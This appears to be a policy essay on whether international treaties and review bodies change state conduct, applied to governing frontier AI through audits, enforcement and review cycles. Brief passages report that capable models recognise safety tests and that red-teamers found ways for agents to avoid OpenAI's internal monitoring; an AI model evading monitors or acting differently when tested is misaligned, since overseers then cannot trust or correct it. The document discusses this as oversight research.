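The largest study of whether treaties work, published in 2022 as *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, found that most do not. Steven Hoffman, who also led the 2019 study of the tobacco convention, spent ten years with colleagues collecting statistical evaluations of treaties between more than two countries. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 such evaluations, as he explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*.

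Only 82 of the evaluations gave enough detail to combine. These covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Some may have done harm. Child labour, for instance, rose under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child but fell under the GATT trade agreement.

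The team also compared four ways of holding members to account: transparency rules, oversight, complaint procedures and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Most of the bodies that might deal with AI have some transparency or oversight but no enforcement, so this result is evidence against their effectiveness.

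Treaties' effects were largest when researchers measured them at signing, much smaller at ratification and absent once a treaty had entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that treaties work mainly through socialization, in which governments take on new norms while they negotiate. If so, lacking binding power may weaken a body less than lawyers would expect.

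The early effect could also come from bargaining. *Before ratification* found that developing countries adopted car emission standards after signing trade agreements with rich countries but before ratification. Its explanation is that they wanted to please groups in the partner country who could have blocked the deal. This incentive exists only when a government expects a valuable treaty, which a conference with nothing to ratify can't offer.

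### What the average hides

The advice about enforcement rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, enforcement mechanisms existed in nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental ones and none of the other 28. So outside trade and finance, the comparison is between two environmental treaties with enforcement mechanisms and 31 treaties without them.

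States also choose whether to accept enforcement. Spilker and Koubi studied 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements and found that "hard" treaties, with precise duties and strong monitoring or enforcement, deterred countries from ratifying. Researchers disagree about how widely this finding applies. If it holds, the selection problem arises here too, because membership in a treaty with penalties partly reflects which countries were most willing to act anyway.

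To pool such different outcomes, the team converted each result to a z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. A tiny effect in a huge dataset can then score as high as a large effect in a small one. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that many treaties may have been studied too little to show a benefit. Finding no average effect across five environmental treaties is weak evidence about the Montreal Protocol.

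The finding on oversight seems to contradict Creamer and Simmons, who found that repeated reviews under the torture convention helped, but the two findings rest on different comparisons. Hoffman's team compared treaties that have an oversight body with treaties that don't, so a committee that half the members ignore still counts as oversight. Creamer and Simmons compared countries that kept coming back for review with countries that rarely or never did.

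The most useful clue for AI may be that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. When a government breaks a commitment in those fields, somebody usually loses money and can react without asking a treaty body. The FATF's grey list works this way too.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What binds | Who reviews | How often | What follows a bad review | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
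| Montreal Protocol | Limits on production and consumption | Expert panels, then all parties | At least every four years | Advice and money, then possible loss of trade rights | Tightened repeatedly |
| Paris Agreement | Duty to pledge and report | Expert teams and other governments | Pledges every five years, reports every two | Questions in public | Tightened until about 2021, then stalled |
| Tobacco convention | Mostly general duties, some with deadlines | Nobody; the secretariat summarises reports | Every two years | Nothing | Packaging rules tightened; effect on smoking small or uneven |
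| Torture convention | Ban on torture, duty to report | Independent experts | Every four years on paper | Publicity and pressure at home | Modest gains where reviews were repeated |
| Nuclear safety convention | General duties | Other countries' regulators | Every three years | A written challenge | Reviews continue; binding rule for old plants failed |
| FATF | Nothing | Visiting experts, then the members | Every several years; lists updated three times a year | Listing, and caution from banks | Laws tightened; effect on crime unclear |
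| Council of Europe AI convention | General duties, once in force | Its conference | First report within two years | Recommendations | Too early to tell |
| Seoul AI commitments | Nothing | Nobody | Never | Nothing | Frameworks appeared, then companies loosened many promises |

Legal force alone doesn't explain the differences in the last column. The FATF's recommendations are not legally binding, yet they changed more laws than the nuclear safety convention did. The frequency of meetings or reviews doesn't explain the differences either, since delegates to the tobacco convention meet more often than the torture committee reviews most countries.

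Six conditions seem to make a ratchet effect more likely. The body needs to influence only a few actors, and it can check what they do. People inside each country can use its findings, and someone outside penalizes the country for a bad review. The regulated industry doesn't control the review, and the most important states take part.

These are only tendencies. Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, and researchers have studied these bodies partly because they are well known. A more obscure example is the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four rich countries, conducted eleven months and four years after governments adopted the code. Both times, most interviewees reported no significant policy change resulting from it. The study attributes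 this failure to a similar but shorter list of missing conditions: incentives that match members' own interests, institutions that promote compliance, and well-funded groups to push for it.

### Few developers, many users

Having few companies to deal with helped the ozone negotiators. The FATF manages with more than 200 jurisdictions, but it asks each for measures a single parliament can enact.

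Frontier AI looks at first like a good candidate for tightening. Only about a dozen developers have published safety frameworks, and most of the strongest developers are in the United States or China. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries seem to do better than those with hundreds. A deal on frontier training could start with two countries.

But closed models have only a short lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

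Once people have downloaded a model, a rule about its use has to reach all of them, much as limits on nitrous oxide would have to reach farmers. But training the model took a well-funded developer with many chips. A treaty body would therefore do better to focus on training and release, and it would have to include the developers of open models from the start. A rule that covered only the leading companies would gain three to seven months before other developers caught up.

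### What a reviewer can check

Compliance with the tanker rules rose once inspectors could check it by looking at ballast tanks. Some AI conduct is similarly easy to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, which helps explain why the Seoul deadline worked, and large data centres are hard to hide. It is much harder to establish whether a model is safe.

The companies' promises make the job harder still, because Stelling and colleagues found the wording so vague that outsiders often can't determine whether a company has kept a commitment. Bengio and colleagues add that no standardised external audits check compliance with the frameworks. The most capable models also recognise safety tests with high accuracy, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

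Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically possible. By this standard, an AI inspector today would be more like the nuclear reviewers who missed the danger at Fukushima than a port official looking at a tank.

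Access does seem to help, though. In 2026 two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its strongest models, according to its own *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The company may have planned this anyway, but the researchers found the gap without any legal power, and OpenAI closed it within months.

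### People who can use the findings

The torture committee had the most effect where journalists, opposition politicians or courts took up its advice. Plenty of people in democracies could do the same for AI, including the British lawmakers who challenged Google and the employees who signed the open letter on pacing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that data from most other countries are sparse.

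These people lack a finding specific enough to use. The finding that Chile's definition of torture was narrower than the treaty's gave a legislator something to put in a bill, which a general statement that AI capabilities are growing faster than governance does not do. A treaty body could help by stating which developer did not run which test, if it had the information and its members let it publish.

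Non-binding reviews would probably have less effect in China, where a researcher who used a foreign review to criticise a domestic company would take a much larger risk than an American researcher would. The torture committee's experience in Venezuela also suggests that publicity achieves little without independent courts.

### Keeping the industry at a distance

The evidence for insulating a body from industry is mixed. The ozone treaty benefited from company experts, while the tobacco conference tries to keep such experts out. But the ozone treaty's panel only supplied information, and governments set the limits. An AI body also needs developers' knowledge, so the ozone arrangement is the more realistic model.

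The companies now have too much control even by that standard. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their confidential information. Their proposed remedies include disclosing financial ties, standard contracts so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and alternatives to having the company pay its own auditor. Several contributors to their report work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits, although that doesn't make the remedies wrong.

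### Who could make a bad AI review costly?

An AI treaty body will probably not have penalties of its own. Even the agencies that inspect for nuclear and chemical weapons can only report violations to the UN Security Council, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out, and the United States and China can each veto action there. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply with an agreement that lacks technical controls on chips. The Paris Agreement relies on much the same incentive. The body's influence would therefore depend on whether anyone else acted on a bad review.

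Insurers are the most popular answer. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes giving AI systems a risk score and letting insurers refuse cover to uncertified ones, assuming that a system nobody will insure is commercially unusable. So far, that assumption holds better for nuclear power than for AI, because a rich company can operate without cover unless a law or a customer requires it. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have been asking regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some would rather leave this market than police it. They recommend that governments settle those requests quickly and require explicit AI cover from companies that want public contracts. A shared liability pool like the one for American reactors would go further by giving developers a stake in one another's safety.

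Governments could also build audits into public procurement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, with the strictest requirements for health and defence. But in the largest recent example of a government using its position as a customer, the pressure was against restrictions. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

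Private buyers seem to care mostly about price and quality. American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and work well, according to a congressional report covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). A bad safety review might change that for a hospital or a bank, whose regulator already asks about its suppliers, but it would probably matter less to a start-up.

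Cloud providers and chip makers have the most direct power, since a developer can't train a frontier model without them. They also have the worst conflict of interest. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and own part of the company, Microsoft has the same relationship with OpenAI, and Google trains its own models on its own chips. While advanced chips are scarce, a supplier that refused one developer could sell to another and lose little money. But no supplier has an obvious reason to refuse unless its own government makes it liable. The US government can already restrict chip sales, as it has done with exports to China for years, but it has used this power against a rival country and not against unsafe developers.

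The European market is probably the best candidate for now, because the EU can already fine developers and restrict their models. A treaty body could supply tests for the EU to require. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The warning applies here because banning a leading American model would hurt the European companies that use it, whereas the ozone bans protected members' own factories. A threat to delay one release until the tests are done would be more credible.

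### Washington, Beijing and the companies in between

The main CFC users joined the Montreal Protocol from the start, while climate policy has suffered each time the United States left. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* estimated how one country's ratification of a treaty changes the odds that others will join. It found that American ratification of the 1992 climate convention changed those odds for countries such as Russia and Mexico, including on unrelated treaties, and that some countries became less likely to join.

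In November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Some AI companies are asking for stronger rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed an earlier call to slow down. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

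Industries rarely ask for limits before a treaty exists. AI companies may want their competitors under the same rules, as DuPont did. Sacks has a point that rules can protect companies that already lead. Beijing could raise the same objection against Washington. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

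AI may be closer to that second situation than a large American lead would suggest. If Chinese models are only months behind, neither side can count on staying ahead, and both have reason to fear terrorists with a downloaded model. But a small gap also gives whoever is in front more to lose by pausing. Frontier AI does worse on this condition than on any of the other five, and they can't make up for it.

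### Eight months against five years

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive environments. Humans could solve all of them, and frontier models scored under 1 percent, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both scores, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

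Eight months is a fair example of how fast a capability can go from almost absent to strong, though the test doesn't measure danger and other abilities improve more slowly. Under the nuclear safety convention, reports are due about seven months before the meeting. If an AI convention had used that timetable, governments would have submitted reports in March saying that current models couldn't do this kind of reasoning, discussed them in October, and had no further chance to do so until 2029.

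The table below compares several review cycles with that pace. Open-weight models take roughly three months to catch up when a closed model gains a new capability, so the last column gives the chance that a scheduled meeting falls within those three months. Assuming that meetings are regular and a capability is equally likely to appear at any time, this chance is three divided by the interval between meetings in months.

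| Process | Interval | Eight-month periods per cycle | Chance of a meeting within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris pledges | 60 months | 7.5 | 5% |
| Nuclear safety reviews | 36 months | 4.5 | 8% |
| Tobacco conference | 24 months | 3 | 13% |
| UN AI panel's report | 12 months | 1.5 | 25% |
| FATF lists | 4 months | 0.5 | 75% |
| A monthly committee | 1 month | 0.1 | 100% |

These figures make the slow bodies look faster than they are, because a meeting may not produce a decision and even an ozone adjustment normally takes six months to become binding. An emergency session could help if the members agree to hold one.

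A state can also withdraw from an agreement before its conference next meets. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement that caps training, because the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A conference that meets every two years would have a one in six chance of meeting during the notice period.

But much of the work doesn't need ministers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they propose that auditors examine slow-changing things such as safety culture periodically, review a company again after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change constantly.

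A treaty body could divide its work in the same way. A small technical staff could collect incident reports, publish the results of tests on new models and update the list of recommended tests every month. It could also keep a public list of developers that have not reported, the easiest part of the FATF's system to copy. Twelve developers reporting monthly would produce 144 reports a year, slightly more than the 129 that all the human rights committees together were receiving, so the reports would have to be short and mostly standardised.

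Member states would keep the power to set binding limits and to decide that a government has broken one. They could save time by agreeing on the response in advance, for example that a model that fails a named test may not be released until the next monthly meeting. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would allow two or three such meetings. Agreeing in advance would give real influence to the people who choose the tests, and some governments would refuse for that reason.

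### Stepping stone or detour?

Supporters of weak bodies see them as preparation. Officials get to know each other, agree on measurements and build up records, so governments can write a binding rule quickly when they want one. The ozone convention helped in this way, and the human rights committees grew stricter over time. Hatz describes research on nuclear safety cooperation which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Governments will likely need the same contact and trust to test one another's AI models, and they won't be able to build that trust in the week of a crisis.

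The opposing argument is that a weak body takes up effort that a strong one needs. Poirier and Hoffman warn that negotiating a treaty may draw attention away from more important initiatives, and they doubt that treaties outside trade and finance are worth the trouble without enforcement. McHardy, who is much more positive about the tobacco convention, also lists high negotiating costs and distant benefits among the drawbacks of treaties. Politicians may even prefer weak treaties. According to Newswise, the economist Marco Battaglini and a colleague argue that signing weak environmental treaties helps incumbents of any party get re-elected, because they can take credit for signing and leave the hard part to whoever governs next.

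Delay is especially harmful if the political opening is short. Hatz recounts that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the atomic bomb made governments consider handing the technology to an international organisation, which would normally have seemed naive. The Cold War then ended the discussion. If an AI disaster produced a similar opening, governments could use it to set up another panel.

It is hard to show that a weak body ever caused such a delay, because the same reluctance among states can both stall a conference and prevent a binding treaty. The climate talks failed to keep binding targets mainly because the large emitters didn't want them. In Europe, at least, soft and hard rules advanced together, with the EU writing its AI Act while the Council of Europe negotiated its convention.

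For AI in late 2026, the detour argument is weaker than it sounds because Washington is not offering a binding treaty that a weak body could displace. The argument would become much stronger if Washington did offer one. A government that wants to guard against such displacement can insist that a new body start with a mandate and a date for negotiating limits, as the ozone convention did. It can also keep passing its own laws in the meantime, which could put the body's findings into effect.
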